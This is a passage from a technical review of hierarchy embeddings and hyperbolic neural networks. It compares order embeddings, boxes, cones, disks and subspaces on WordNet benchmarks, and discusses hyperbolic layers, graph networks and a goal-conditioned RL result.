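Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to keep points away from the edge. Norm clipping shortens any Euclidean vector longer than a chosen length before the exponential map carries it into hyperbolic space. Mishne and colleagues note that many implementations impose some form of maximum radius, with little discussion of how it affects the results.

A learned scale is more flexible. De Sa and colleagues train a factor τ together with the points, so that τ times the hyperbolic distance matches the graph distance. They typically keep τ at 0.1 or more, so a well-fitted link is at most about 10 units long. On a graph of 1,025 computer scientists and their doctoral advisers, the learned scale changed MAP from 0.481 to 0.508 in 50 dimensions and from 0.688 to 0.681 in 100. Adding a weighting that favours short distances raised the scores far more, to 0.775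 and 0.882.

With either method, long links use the curvature but push points towards the edge of the ball, where the arithmetic becomes unreliable. Short links avoid this problem but leave each family of nodes in a nearly flat region. The table shows the effect of fitting 19 levels inside the ball. The last column gives the ratio from the earlier example of two children at right angles from their parent, which is 1 in a tree and 0.707 in flat space.

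| Limit on the radius | Longest possible link | Direct route ÷ route through parent |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (37.4) | 1.97 | 0.83 |
| 32-bit (17.3) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 2017 safety margin (12.2) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| bfloat16 (6.2) | 0.33 | 0.71 |

In bfloat16, the siblings are arranged almost exactly as in flat space. Extra dimensions help little, because they allow many children to be at right angles to one another but hardly any further apart. Changing c does not help either, because the limit applies to the radius in units of 1/√c. Measured embeddings from trained vision-language models also include points in this nearly flat region, though arithmetic may not be the cause.

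Shallow taxonomies largely avoid the problem. With three levels instead of 19, links can be 5.8 units long in 32-bit arithmetic, which gives a ratio of 0.94. Even in bfloat16, the ratio can reach 0.84. De Sa and colleagues accordingly expect the greatest savings for short, bushy hierarchies and much smaller savings for graphs with long chains.

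## How can geometry say that one concept is a kind of another?

Distance is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether owl or bird is more general. Closeness also isn't transitive. If owl is 2 units from bird and bird is 2 units from animal, owl can be almost 4 units from animal. Nickel and Kiela made their score directional by including distance from the origin, but the scores for owl–bird and bird–animal still don't guarantee anything about the score for owl–animal.

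Representing each concept as a region solves both problems. If owl's region lies inside bird's and bird's lies inside animal's, then owl's lies inside animal's, and two different regions can't each lie inside the other. The methods below differ mainly in the shape of their regions. Each has a violation score that measures how far one region sticks out of another. Training lowers this score for true pairs and raises it for false ones.

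### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, give each concept a vector of non-negative coordinates. Concept x is a kind of y if every coordinate of x is at least as large as the same coordinate of y. In two dimensions, the region of y is the quadrant that starts at y and extends up and to the right without end. The origin is above everything else in the hierarchy. The violation score for "x is a kind of y" is

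E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖².

Two coordinates are enough for any tree. Walk through the tree from the root, finishing each branch before starting the next, and number the concepts as they come up. Then repeat the walk, taking the branches in the opposite order:

| | animal | bird | owl | parrot | mammal | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Right to left | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

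Owl, at (2, 6), exceeds bird, at (1, 4), in both coordinates, so the violation for "an owl is a bird" is 0. For "an owl is a mammal", y − x is (2, −5) and the violation is 4. For "a bird is an owl", the violation is 5. Concepts on different branches always appear in opposite orders in the two walks, so the rule is correct for every pair. A tree of WordNet's size would need two 17-bit whole numbers per noun. These points represent the hierarchy exactly in flat space, although the distances between them mean little.

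Concepts with several parents may need more coordinates. The encoding with one coordinate per concept is an order embedding that works for every taxonomy.

Order embeddings cannot make two concepts exclude each other, because any two quadrants overlap. The point (4, 4) lies in both bird's quadrant and mammal's. Some versions treat a quadrant's volume as a probability. For these, Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) prove in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* that if the coordinates are independent, learning that something is a mammal can never make it less likely to be a bird.

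### Boxes

Vilnis and colleagues therefore use bounded regions. Each concept is a box inside a unit cube, defined by a lower and an upper corner, and the box's volume is the concept's probability. The probability of concept a given concept b is the volume their boxes share divided by the volume of b's box.

In a unit square, suppose a bird box spans 0 to 0.4 horizontally and the full height, and an owl box spans 0.1 to 0.2 horizontally and the lower half of the height. Their areas are 0.4 and 0.05. The owl box lies inside the bird box, so the probability of bird given owl is 1, while the probability of owl given bird is 0.125. A mammal box that starts at 0.6 horizontally overlaps neither. The violation score is the negative natural logarithm of P(bird | owl), which is 0 here and would be 0.69 if half of the owl box lay outside the bird box.

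When two boxes don't touch, a small move leaves their shared volume at zero, which gives gradient descent no direction during training. In that case, Vilnis and colleagues replace the shared volume with the sum of the two boxes' volumes minus the volume of the smallest box that contains both. Raising this quantity pulls the boxes together.

They also trained a two-dimensional model of 19 concepts on single and pairwise probabilities only, then used it to estimate probabilities for longer combinations. The model's probability of deer was 0.12 with no other information, 0.73 given a herbivorous animal that isn't white, and 0.80 given that the animal also isn't a rabbit.

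### Entailment cones

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, use cones in the Poincaré ball. The cone at a point x opens directly away from the origin. Its half-aperture, the angle between its axis and its edge, is

ψ(x) = arcsin( K(1 − ‖x‖²) / ‖x‖ ),

where K is a constant. With K = 0.1 the half-aperture is 82 degrees at ‖x‖ = 0.1, 8.6 degrees at 0.5 and 1.2 degrees at 0.9, so general concepts near the centre get wide cones. Let Ξ(x, y) be the angle at x between the outward direction and the shortest path to y. Then y is a kind of x if Ξ(x, y) ≤ ψ(x), and the violation is max(0, Ξ(x, y) − ψ(x)). If bird is at 0.5 and the path to owl leaves at 5 degrees, the violation is 0. At 12 degrees it is 3.4 degrees.

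The aperture has to shrink at just this rate for the cones to nest. In terms of hyperbolic distance d from the origin, the formula is sin ψ = 2K / sinh d. By the hyperbolic law of sines, the product of sinh d and the sine of the angle to the outward direction is constant along a shortest path. The edge of bird's cone is a shortest path on which this product starts at 2K, so at every point further out it makes exactly the angle that the formula gives for a cone there. If owl sits on that edge, the edge of its own cone runs along it. If owl sits further in, its cone still stays inside bird's, because edges on the same side never cross. Anything in owl's cone is therefore also in bird's, so the relation is transitive.

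Close to the origin the formula gives a sine greater than 1, so no cones are defined within a radius of 0.099 when K = 0.1. Just outside this region the cones are very wide, and in some trained vision-language models they widen until they exclude nothing.

The flat version has sin ψ = K/‖x‖, and its cones nest for the same reason.

### Disks and shadows

Suzuki, Takahama and Onoda (2019), in *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, give each concept a centre and a radius. The disk with centre y and radius s counts as inside the disk with centre x and radius r if

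d(x, y) ≤ r − s,

and the violation is d(x, y) − r + s. If bird has radius 5, owl has radius 1 and their centres are 3 apart, the violation is −1 for "an owl is a bird" and 7 for "a bird is an owl". Transitivity follows from the triangle inequality, so the method works in flat, spherical or hyperbolic space.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that order embeddings and hyperbolic cones are both special cases of disk embeddings, which represent each concept as a disk. A cone in the Poincaré ball, extended outwards, meets the ball's boundary in a disk. One cone lies inside another exactly when its disk lies inside the other's. These disks lie on an ordinary sphere, which has positive curvature.

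Flat cones also correspond to patches on a sphere of directions. If a hyperbolic cone's patch has angular radius β, a flat cone in the same direction at distance K / sin β from the origin has the same patch. With K = 0.1, a point 0.5 from the center of the ball moves to distance 2 in flat space, and one at 0.9 moves to 90. Flat cones can therefore encode every set of hypernym pairs that hyperbolic cones can, in the same number of dimensions.

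*Shadow Cones* explains the hole at the origin. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023) place a light source in hyperbolic space, and y is a kind of x if x blocks light from reaching y. When the source is a ball around the origin, the shadows are exactly Ganea and colleagues' cones, and the hole is the inside of the ball.

In the "umbral" version, the source is a single point and each concept is a ball of fixed hyperbolic radius ρ. Concept y is a kind of x if y's ball is entirely in the shadow of x's. The version that did best in their larger tests uses the half-space model, with the light infinitely far above. If p is a concept's sideways position and h its height, and c = 1, then y is a kind of x when

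‖p_x − p_y‖ ≤ sinh ρ · (h_x − h_y).

This is the rule for flat disks with radius h sinh ρ. Curvature still affects training, because Yu and colleagues measure violations by hyperbolic distance.

### Hidden pairs in WordNet

Ganea and colleagues devised the test that most later papers use. They removed WordNet's root, which left 82,114 nouns. The training data always includes the direct links, plus 0, 10, 25 or 50% of the other 578,477 pairs, all of which follow from the direct links by transitivity. The test uses another 5% of these inferred pairs, mixed with ten times as many false pairs. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs found, and 100 is perfect.

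The disk scores in the table come from Suzuki and colleagues, the umbral scores from Yu and colleagues, and the rest from Ganea and colleagues. Each cell gives the F1 score in five dimensions, then in ten.

| Method | 0% of implied pairs | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat points, distance | 26.8 / 29.4 | 71.3 / 75.4 | 73.8 / 78.4 | 72.8 / 78.1 |
| Poincaré points, distance | 29.4 / 28.9 | 70.2 / 71.4 | 78.2 / 82.0 | 83.6 / 85.3 |
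| Order embeddings | 34.4 / 43.0 | 70.2 / 69.7 | 75.9 / 79.4 | 81.7 / 84.1 |
| Flat cones | 28.5 / 31.3 | 69.7 / 81.5 | 75.0 / 84.5 | 77.4 / 81.6 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 29.2 / 32.2 | 80.1 / 85.9 | 86.0 / 91.0 | 92.8 / 94.4 |
| Flat disks | 35.6 / 45.6 | 38.9 / 54.0 | 42.5 / 65.8 | 45.1 / 72.0 |
| Spherical disks | 37.5 / 42.0 | 84.8 / 86.4 | 90.5 / 91.5 | 93.4 / 93.9 |
| Hyperbolic disks | 32.9 / 36.5 | 69.1 / 79.7 | 81.3 / 90.5 | 83.1 / 94.2 |
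| Umbral cones | 45.2 / 52.2 | 87.8 / 89.4 | 94.2 / 95.7 | 96.4 / 97.0 |

(The two distance methods use Nickel and Kiela's score to get a direction.)

The scores in the 0% column are disappointing, because a program that follows chains of direct links would score 100. The training data implies every test pair. The regions are transitive by construction, but trained embeddings do not satisfy all the direct links, and one unsatisfied link can break every chain that includes it.

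### The hierarchy upside down

Suzuki and colleagues also reversed every pair in WordNet, so that each noun had to contain its hypernyms and "entity" had to fit inside everything else. In ten dimensions, with half of the implied pairs in training, scores fell from 93.8 to 75.8 for hyperbolic cones and from 84.1 to 41.4 for order embeddings. Scores for disks fell much less, from 94.2 to 88.2 in hyperbolic space, from 93.9 to 90.1 on the sphere and from 72.0 to 70.6 in flat space.

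Disks have an advantage here because the rule depends only on the difference between two radii. Suzuki and colleagues allow negative radii, so flipping the sign of every radius reverses all the pairs exactly. The patches that correspond to cones always have positive radii, which rules out this flip. But with only 10% of the implied pairs in training, spherical disks fell from 86.4 to 60.6. A reversed solution as good as the original exists, so training must have failed to find it.

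The result matters for data such as citation networks, where an item can have huge numbers of both ancestors and descendants. A taxonomy like WordNet, whose nouns have few ancestors, rarely needs it.

### Conjunction, negation and exclusion

Every family can represent a concept with several parents by placing it where the parents' regions overlap. They differ in what else they can represent:

| Region | "Both A and B" | "Not A" | A and B exclude each other |
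|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrants | another quadrant | not a quadrant | impossible |
| Cones | usually not a cone | not a cone | separate cones |
| Boxes | another box | not a box | separate boxes |
| Flat or hyperbolic disks | usually not a disk | not a disk | separate disks |
| Subspaces | another subspace | another subspace | subspaces that share only the zero vector |

Yang and Chen (2025), in *RegD*, point out that cones are a poor fit for ontologies (taxonomies with further logical relations), which often define a concept as the conjunction of two others. Boxes can represent conjunctions directly. They can also be used to answer questions that contain "not", as in the deer example, by adding and subtracting volumes, but there is no box for "not white" to store and reuse.

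Subspaces, the regions in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, have a counterpart for each operation. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin. Let P be the matrix that projects vectors onto a concept's subspace. The trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the number of dimensions the subspace has. The degree to which A is a kind of B is

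Tr(P_A P_B) / Tr(P_A).

If a plane represents bird and a line in that plane represents owl, then owl is a kind of bird to degree 1, and bird is a kind of owl to degree 1/2. One minus the degree measures how much the "is a kind of" relation is violated. During training, the method replaces P with a softened version whose number of dimensions can change gradually.

"Not A" is the set of all vectors perpendicular to A. This differs from ordinary negation, since a vector at 45 degrees to A belongs neither to A nor to "not A", but it still works well in practice. The subspace paper trained sentence encoders on a standard set of entailment examples, then tested them on 600 combined statements without further training. On statements with a negated part, subspaces scored an entailed statement higher than a contradicted one 90 to 96% of the time, while ordinary vectors did so 49 to 69% of the time.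 On conjunctions, subspaces reached 95 to 97% and boxes 90 to 92%.

### Rivals without hyperbolic coordinates

On WordNet reconstruction, the 128-dimensional subspaces reached a MAP of 0.986, compared with 0.951 for flat vectors in 128 dimensions and 0.928 for Lorentz embeddings in ten. On HyperLex, they scored 0.683, compared with 0.590 for embeddings that represent each concept as a bell curve in 50 dimensions, 0.512 for five-dimensional Poincaré embeddings and 0.389 for five-dimensional flat embeddings.

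In the hidden-pair test, subspaces scored 53.4, 94.3, 95.9 and 95.5 with 0, 10, 25 and 50% of the implied pairs in training. They clearly beat the ten-dimensional umbral cones at 10% but trailed them at 50%. Flat space can therefore work for this task, but the subspaces need far more memory than the cones. Each concept is a 128 × 128 matrix during training, which is 16,384 numbers instead of ten, though the matrices can be compressed about fourfold afterwards with little loss.

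RegD uses balls and boxes in low-dimensional flat space. Its score adds a "depth" term to the usual measure of how far one region sticks out of another. For balls with centres c₁ and c₂ and radii r₁ and r₂, the term is

(‖c₁ − c₂‖² + (r₁ − r₂)²) / (r₁r₂).

When trained on only the direct links between WordNet's nouns, RegD's balls scored 58.4 in five dimensions and 59.1 in ten. Umbral cones scored 45.2 and 52.2, and a plain ball method scored 28.6 and 29.5. Yang and Chen describe RegD as operating entirely in Euclidean space, but they also prove that half its depth term, plus 1, equals the hyperbolic cosine of the distance between two points in a hyperbolic space with one more dimension. Each point represents a ball, and its height is the ball's radius. The depth term therefore ranks pairs in the same order as hyperbolic distance would, so RegD's success supports hyperbolic distance more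 than it counts against it.

Flat boxes provide stronger evidence against curvature. On hypernym pairs extracted from text with Hearst's patterns, they scored 46.8 in ten dimensions, against 32.6 for umbral cones. On MCG, a large concept graph, the scores were 55.5 and 40.1. However, a box uses two numbers per dimension. The ranking also depends on the number of dimensions. In Yu and colleagues' own test on WordNet's mammals, with 90% of the implied pairs in training, the best shadow cones beat the best flat boxes by 79.0 to 48.2 in two dimensions, but the boxes led by 97.6 to 92.6 in five.

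### Containment or curvature?

The clearest evidence for the containment rule comes from embeddings in flat space. Vendrov and colleagues held out 4,000 WordNet pairs for testing and trained 50-dimensional embeddings twice, once with the order rule and once with a symmetric distance. The order rule classified 90.6% of the test pairs correctly, and the symmetric distance 84.2%. Chaining the known pairs, without any training, gives 88.2%, so of the two only the order rule beat that baseline. Box embeddings later reached 92.2% on the same test.

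Taken at face value, Ganea and colleagues' results show that containment and curvature each help, and that using both helps most. In ten dimensions, with half of the implied pairs in training, flat distance scored 78.1, hyperbolic distance 85.3, flat cones 81.6 and hyperbolic cones 94.4.

However, the hyperbolic cones started from trained Poincaré embeddings, while the flat cones started from flat embeddings. When Ganea and colleagues started flat cones from Poincaré embeddings, they did about as well as the hyperbolic cones. This fits the conversion between the two kinds of cone. Curvature does not change which hierarchies cones can represent, but it can help training find a good arrangement. Disks in spherical space, which has positive curvature, also started from Poincaré embeddings and matched the hyperbolic cones.

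Flat disks and umbral cones follow the same containment rule, but in ten dimensions with 10% of the implied pairs, flat disks scored 54.0 and umbral cones scored 89.4. The papers used different losses and training settings, so not all of this gap is due to geometry. A good part of it probably comes from how each method measures errors. If a disk sticks out of its parent by 0.011, the flat violation is 0.011 whatever the disk's size. With sinh ρ = 1, the hyperbolic violation is 3.9 for a disk of radius 0.001 and 0.008 for a disk of radius 1. Specific concepts have tiny disks, so their errors add little to a flat loss, while hyperbolic distance measures each error relative to the disk's size.

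On this evidence, containment gives the relation its direction and transitivity, and hyperbolic distance makes the regions easier to train in few dimensions. A loss in flat space that divided errors by the size of the region might have much the same effect. None of the comparisons between flat and hyperbolic cones and disks went beyond ten dimensions, while in Bansal and Benton's replication flat points caught up with hyperbolic ones at 50.

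## How are neural network layers built in hyperbolic space, and do they help?

The methods described so far store one point per concept and move those points during training. A neural network instead computes a point for each input, so it can also place a sentence or image it never saw in training. An ordinary layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation, to each coordinate. Training adjusts W and b.

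These steps do not carry over to a curved space. In the Poincaré ball, which has radius 1, adding 0.6 and 0.6 along the same line from the center gives 1.2, which is outside the ball. In the Lorentz model, the sum of two points on the hyperboloid lies above it. Hyperbolic layers therefore need substitutes for addition and multiplication. Some researchers have built these by mapping points to the flat tangent space and back, and others have built operations that stay on the hyperboloid.

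### The detour through the tangent space

Ganea and colleagues worked out the first approach in 2018. In place of addition they use Möbius addition, which for c = 1 is

x ⊕ y = ( (1 + 2⟨x, y⟩ + ‖y‖²) x + (1 − ‖x‖²) y ) / (1 + 2⟨x, y⟩ + ‖x‖²‖y‖²).

When both points lie on a line through the origin, this reduces to (x + y)/(1 + xy), so 0.6 ⊕ 0.6 is about 0.88, still inside the ball. Otherwise, the order matters. For example, (0.5, 0) ⊕ (0, 0.5) is about (0.59, 0.35), but swapping the two points gives about (0.35, 0.59).

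Multiplication by a matrix becomes

exp₀(W log₀(x)).

To apply a weight matrix W to a point in hyperbolic space, a layer uses the logarithmic map to convert the point to a vector in a flat tangent space, multiplies that vector by W, and uses the exponential map to return the result to hyperbolic space. It applies activation functions the same way. It adds the bias b to a point x by Möbius addition, written x ⊕ b.

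The trouble starts when such layers follow one another. Without biases, two of them give

exp₀(W₂ log₀(exp₀(W₁ log₀(x)))) = exp₀(W₂W₁ log₀(x)),

because the exponential map at the end of the first layer and the logarithmic map at the start of the second undo each other. The same happens with activations in between. A stack of a hundred layers is then a flat network with one map at each end. If the inputs were flat vectors to begin with, the first map cancels too, and if the output goes back to the tangent space for a flat classifier, nothing hyperbolic remains. Ganea and colleagues point out the cancellation themselves, and note that only the Möbius biases distinguish their model from a flat one. Near the origin even that difference fades, since Möbius addition there is almost ordinary addition.

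One set of experiments compared hyperbolic and flat five-dimensional networks that read two sentences word by word. On SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, the network decides whether the first sentence implies the second. A fully hyperbolic gated recurrent network, a type with a learned memory, got 81.2% right, and its flat counterpart got 81.5%. The other task was artificial and more tree-like. The network had to recognise the opening of a random sentence after 10% of its words had changed. Here the hyperbolic gated network scored 97.1% against 96.0% for the flat one, and a simpler recurrent network gained much more from hyperbolic geometry, scoring 96.9% against 89.6%. With half of the words changed, however, the simple hyperbolic network scored well below the flat one (62.9% against 72.1%). The benefit therefore depended on the tree-like structure, and most of it disappeared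 when the flat network was gated too.

### Layers on the hyperboloid

Chen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Hyperbolic Neural Networks*, drop both maps. Their basic layer multiplies all the Lorentz coordinates of x by a matrix and takes the result as the spatial part of the output. The time-like coordinate then follows from the equation of the hyperboloid:

y = ( √(‖Wx‖² + 1/c) , Wx ).

Every output lies on the surface by construction. The layer is also more flexible. The linear maps that preserve the hyperboloid are combinations of rotations, which turn it around the origin, and boosts, which move the origin elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prove that their layer can produce both, while multiplication in the tangent space never produces a boost. (The proof leaves out the Möbius bias, which does move points away from the origin.)

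The name "fully hyperbolic" overstates what these layers do. Most matrices W are not combinations of rotations and boosts, so the layer doesn't preserve hyperbolic distances. *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2023) notes that Chen and colleagues call their general formula a relaxation. The spatial part of the output is an ordinary linear layer applied to the spatial part of the input together with one extra number, √(‖x‖² + 1/c), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input's spatial part. A stack of these layers is therefore a flat network with one extra input per layer, until a later step measures a hyperbolic distance.

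A more practical problem is that the outputs move outwards slowly. With c = 1, the distance of y from the origin is arsinh ‖Wx‖, which grows like a logarithm. To move an output from distance 5 to distance 10, training has to make ‖Wx‖ about 150 times larger. Van der Klis, Chávez Torres and colleagues (2026) use this in *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* to prove that if each training step changes W by a bounded amount, n steps can increase the distance by at most order ln n. A hierarchy of depth h then needs on the order of eʰ steps. The bound applies to a single layer. In a stack of L layers the gains can add up, which by the same reasoning lowers the requirement to roughly e^(h/L) steps.

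### Distances to hyperplanes

Their remedy comes from hyperbolic classification. A standard classifier gives each class a flat boundary, a hyperplane, and scores an input by its signed distance to that boundary times a learned weight. Ganea and colleagues use a hyperbolic hyperplane instead, made up of all shortest paths that leave a chosen point at right angles to a chosen arrow. In Lorentz coordinates, if v is the arrow, the distance is

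d(x, H) = (1/√c) arsinh( √c |⟨x, v⟩| / ‖v‖ ).

Such a boundary works well for separating one branch of a tree from the rest, for the same reason that branches stay apart in Sarkar's construction. If the boundary meets a ray from the origin at right angles, 3 units from the origin, everything beyond it lies within 5.7 degrees of the ray. One boundary can therefore separate a narrow branch from its neighbours at every depth.

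Ganea and colleagues tested a hyperbolic classifier on Poincaré embeddings of WordNet's nouns, where it had to decide whether a noun belongs under a category such as "mammal". In three dimensions it reached an F1 score of 87.5 for mammals, against 44.9 for the better of two flat classifiers. In ten dimensions the scores for mammals were 91.4 and 77.8, but there was no gap for "animal" or "group". All three classifiers worked on vectors trained with hyperbolic distance, which favours the hyperbolic one. When they trained the whole network together on SNLI, they saw no clear advantage from the hyperbolic classifier.

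The same distance can replace the matrix product inside a network, because an ordinary layer's output coordinates are also scaled distances to hyperplanes, one per row of W. Shimizu, Mukuta and Harada (2020) used this interpretation in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks++* to build layers in the Poincaré ball, and van der Klis and colleagues have since done the same in the Lorentz model. The outputs of these Lorentz layers move outwards in proportion to the number of training steps, as in a flat network. The layers also store intermediate results for reuse, and a ResNet-18, a standard image network, built with them trains 3.5 times as fast as earlier Lorentz versions and 7.5 times as fast as Poincaré ones. *Intrinsic Lorentz Neural Network* (2026) also builds its layers from distances to hyperplanes.

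### Averages and attention

In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each layer also combines information from different tokens, using a mechanism called attention. For every token, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each of the other tokens. The comparisons give weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average a third set of vectors, the values.

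Hyperbolic attention can use minus the distance between query and key as the score. If two keys are 1 and 3 units from the query, the usual exponential weighting gives them weights of 88% and 12%. Averaging the values is harder. The natural average is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the values, but it has no closed formula with ordinary hyperbolic distance. Chen and colleagues use a centroid that is easy to compute in the Lorentz model. They add the weighted vectors, which gives a vector above the bowl, and shrink it until it lies on the surface. For two points with equal weights, this centroid is the exact midpoint.

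The best argument for hyperbolic attention is that it averages concepts to a point near their common ancestor. The shortest hyperbolic path between owl and parrot passes near bird, so their midpoint is close to bird. This holds only if the network has arranged its points as a tree, well away from the origin.

Transformers also need residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks remain trainable. In a curved space, the output can be treated as an arrow starting at the input point, and the exponential map at that point gives the point it leads to. In the Lorentz model, taking the centroid of the input and output requires less computation. Newer designs try to avoid exponential and logarithmic maps altogether. Hypformer, a 2024 transformer designed to be efficient and fully hyperbolic, uses essentially the basic layer of Chen and colleagues with a bias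 added. Patil and colleagues classify hyperbolic language models partly by whether they rely on these maps.

### Graph convolution

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic layers comes from graphs. A graph convolutional network (GCN) starts with a list of features for each node and repeatedly replaces a node's vector with a weighted average over its neighbours. Chami, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted this to the hyperboloid in a model called HGCN. Each layer does the following:

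1. It multiplies by a matrix in the tangent space at the origin and adds a bias that moves the point along a shortest path.
2. It maps the neighbours of each node into the tangent space at that node, averages them there with attention weights, and maps the result back.
3. It applies the activation in the tangent space at the origin and returns to a hyperboloid whose curvature may differ from the last one.

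The averaging happens around each node, not around the origin, so the maps do not all cancel. The curvature of each layer is trainable.

Learned curvature helped more than attention did in tests of link prediction on an airport network and a simulated disease-spread graph. On the disease graph, the score was 82.0 with attention alone, 89.1 with learned curvature alone and 90.8 with both. However, Chami and colleagues prove that changing the curvature doesn't change which links the final step can express, provided the points and the step's two settings are rescaled to match. They attribute the gain to easier training and limited numerical precision. The gain is therefore not evidence that the data has a particular curvature.

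All models in the main comparison used 16 dimensions. HGCN did best on graphs with low δ, which measures how far a graph is from a tree and is 0 for an exact tree. Averaged over those graphs, it made 45% fewer errors in link prediction than the best earlier deep network. On Cora, a citation network with δ = 11, a Euclidean graph network with attention beat HGCN by 93.7 to 92.9 on link prediction and by 83.0 to 79.9 on node labels. One would expect this pattern if hyperbolic geometry helps with trees.

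### The unit ball again

Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, found a simpler explanation for much of it. In the published code, two lines forced the vectors of a flat baseline into a ball of radius 1. That is the same restriction that very probably spoiled the 2017 Euclidean baseline on WordNet. The baseline was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that sees each node's features but none of the graph's links. With the two lines removed, it scored as follows:

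| Task | δ | GCN, flat | MLP, published | MLP, corrected | HGCN | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, links | 0 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 98.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| Disease, labels | 0 | 69.7 | 28.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 | 96.0 |
| Disease-M, links | 0 | 66.0 | 55.3 | 99.1 | 78.1 | – |
| Airport, links | 1 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Airport, labels | 1 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 90.9 |

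(Links are scored by how often a true link ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 50. Labels are scored by F1.)

The corrected MLP matches or beats HGCN on every task here. Since the MLP ignores the graph, this provides little evidence on whether flat or curved geometry works better. It does show that a model can get most of the answers from the features alone, so these tasks can't measure how well a model uses a tree. Other papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, copied the test set-up along with its faulty baseline. Katsman and Gilbert also object that HGCN maps features, not nodes, into hyperbolic space. Sarkar's theorem is about the distances between nodes in the tree, and the distances between their features need not be similar.

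The exception is disease labels, where the network of Chen and colleagues scores far higher than the corrected MLP, and Katsman's earlier hyperbolic residual network reaches 95.4. However, the table uses the original scores for the flat graph networks, so it is unclear how well a carefully tuned one would do.

To create a test that does need the graph, Katsman and Gilbert built a tree of 1,111 nodes in which every node above the bottom level has ten children, and gave each node random features. The MLP scored 54.4 on links, a flat GCN 55.5 and the hyperbolic network of Chen and colleagues 68.4. They take this as a case where hyperbolic treatment helps, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. Most links in this tree lead to a leaf, and hiding a leaf's only link removes all information about which parent it had. The remaining links still show which nodes have many children. If the false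 pairs are random, a rule that prefers any pair containing such a node would score about 90. None of the three networks fully captures this simple pattern, though the hyperbolic one captures more of it than the others.

Researchers still use the older results as evidence. Van der Klis and colleagues, for example, cite HGCN to support the claim that hyperbolic graph networks are powerful and broadly applicable.

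### Finding the way through a maze

The strongest recent result comes from a different field, reinforcement learning (RL), which improves behaviour by trial and error. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, October 2026) trains simulated robots to reach any given goal, often in a maze. It uses contrastive RL, in which one network embeds the robot's current state and action, and another embeds the goal. Training pulls a state towards places the robot reached later in the same run and pushes it away from places reached in other runs. The robot then learns actions that bring it close to the goal in the embedding.

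The usual method measures closeness by Euclidean distance. Klein and colleagues keep the Euclidean networks but add an exponential map and one Hypformer-style Lorentz layer at the end. They then measure closeness by hyperbolic distance, with c = 0.5. These additions contain only 8,448 parameters.

Their main comparison is with the very deep flat networks that Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The task is to steer a humanoid through a U-shaped maze, and the score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spends at the goal:

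| | Hyperbolic | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | up to 1,024 |
| Parameters | 12.9 million | 169.9 million |
| Simulated steps per second | 3,722 | 303 |
| Steps at the goal | 240 | about 100 |

Klein and colleagues took the Euclidean score from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the 1,024-layer network, though they did measure its speed. Their own Euclidean agents, with up to 64 layers, rarely stayed at the goal. Some vaulted over the wall and fell on the other side, while the hyperbolic agents walked around the corner.

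At 16 layers, hyperbolic agents did better on most of the tasks, not just one maze. In a separate set of eight tasks, agents learned from recorded runs. Replacing only the part that measures closeness with a hyperbolic one raised their average success rate on seven of these tasks. The largest gain was from 43.7% to 80.2%, and the one loss was from 23.5% to 20.5%.

Klein and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the mazes. Routes between nearby places are nearly straight, but walls force detours over longer distances, and route distances become more tree-like as measured by relative delta. Consistent with this, flattening the geometry to c = 0.01 removed the advantage on two ant mazes. For a humanoid in an open arena, where all routes are straight, c = 0.5 did worse than flat space and c = 0.01 matched it. However, the hyperbolic agent also did better at pushing a ball across an open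 arena, which does not follow from their explanation.

The curvature test makes it unlikely that the extra layer alone produced the gain, but it is less clear that the gain comes from tree-like structure. A U-shaped corridor has no side branches, so its route distances are close to those along a single line, which fits into flat space without distortion. Delta is low for such a corridor because a line counts as a tree, but the exponential growth in volume of hyperbolic space doesn't help there. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the gain either, since the embeddings had 64 dimensions in the live tasks and 512 in the recorded ones, while on WordNet flat embeddings had caught up with hyperbolic ones by 50 dimensions.

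Training is therefore the more likely explanation. A flat network receives the robot's position as coordinates, which make straight-line distance easy to learn, and Klein and colleagues suspect that the network needs many layers to unlearn it. Hyperbolic distance may simply weaken this bias toward straight-line distance. A flat distance that levels off as points move apart, such as the logarithm of straight-line distance, might do the same, but Klein and colleagues did not test one.

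## Do vision-language and language models trained with hyperbolic geometry use it?

Klein and colleagues fixed the curvature for their maze agents in advance, but hyperbolic vision-language models usually learn the curvature parameter, c, during training. It starts at 1, and it fell to 0.1, the lowest value the code allows, in every model that Kim and colleagues or Byrman and colleagues trained with the usual settings. The models' embeddings also stay so close to the origin that the space around them is almost flat.

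### MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP

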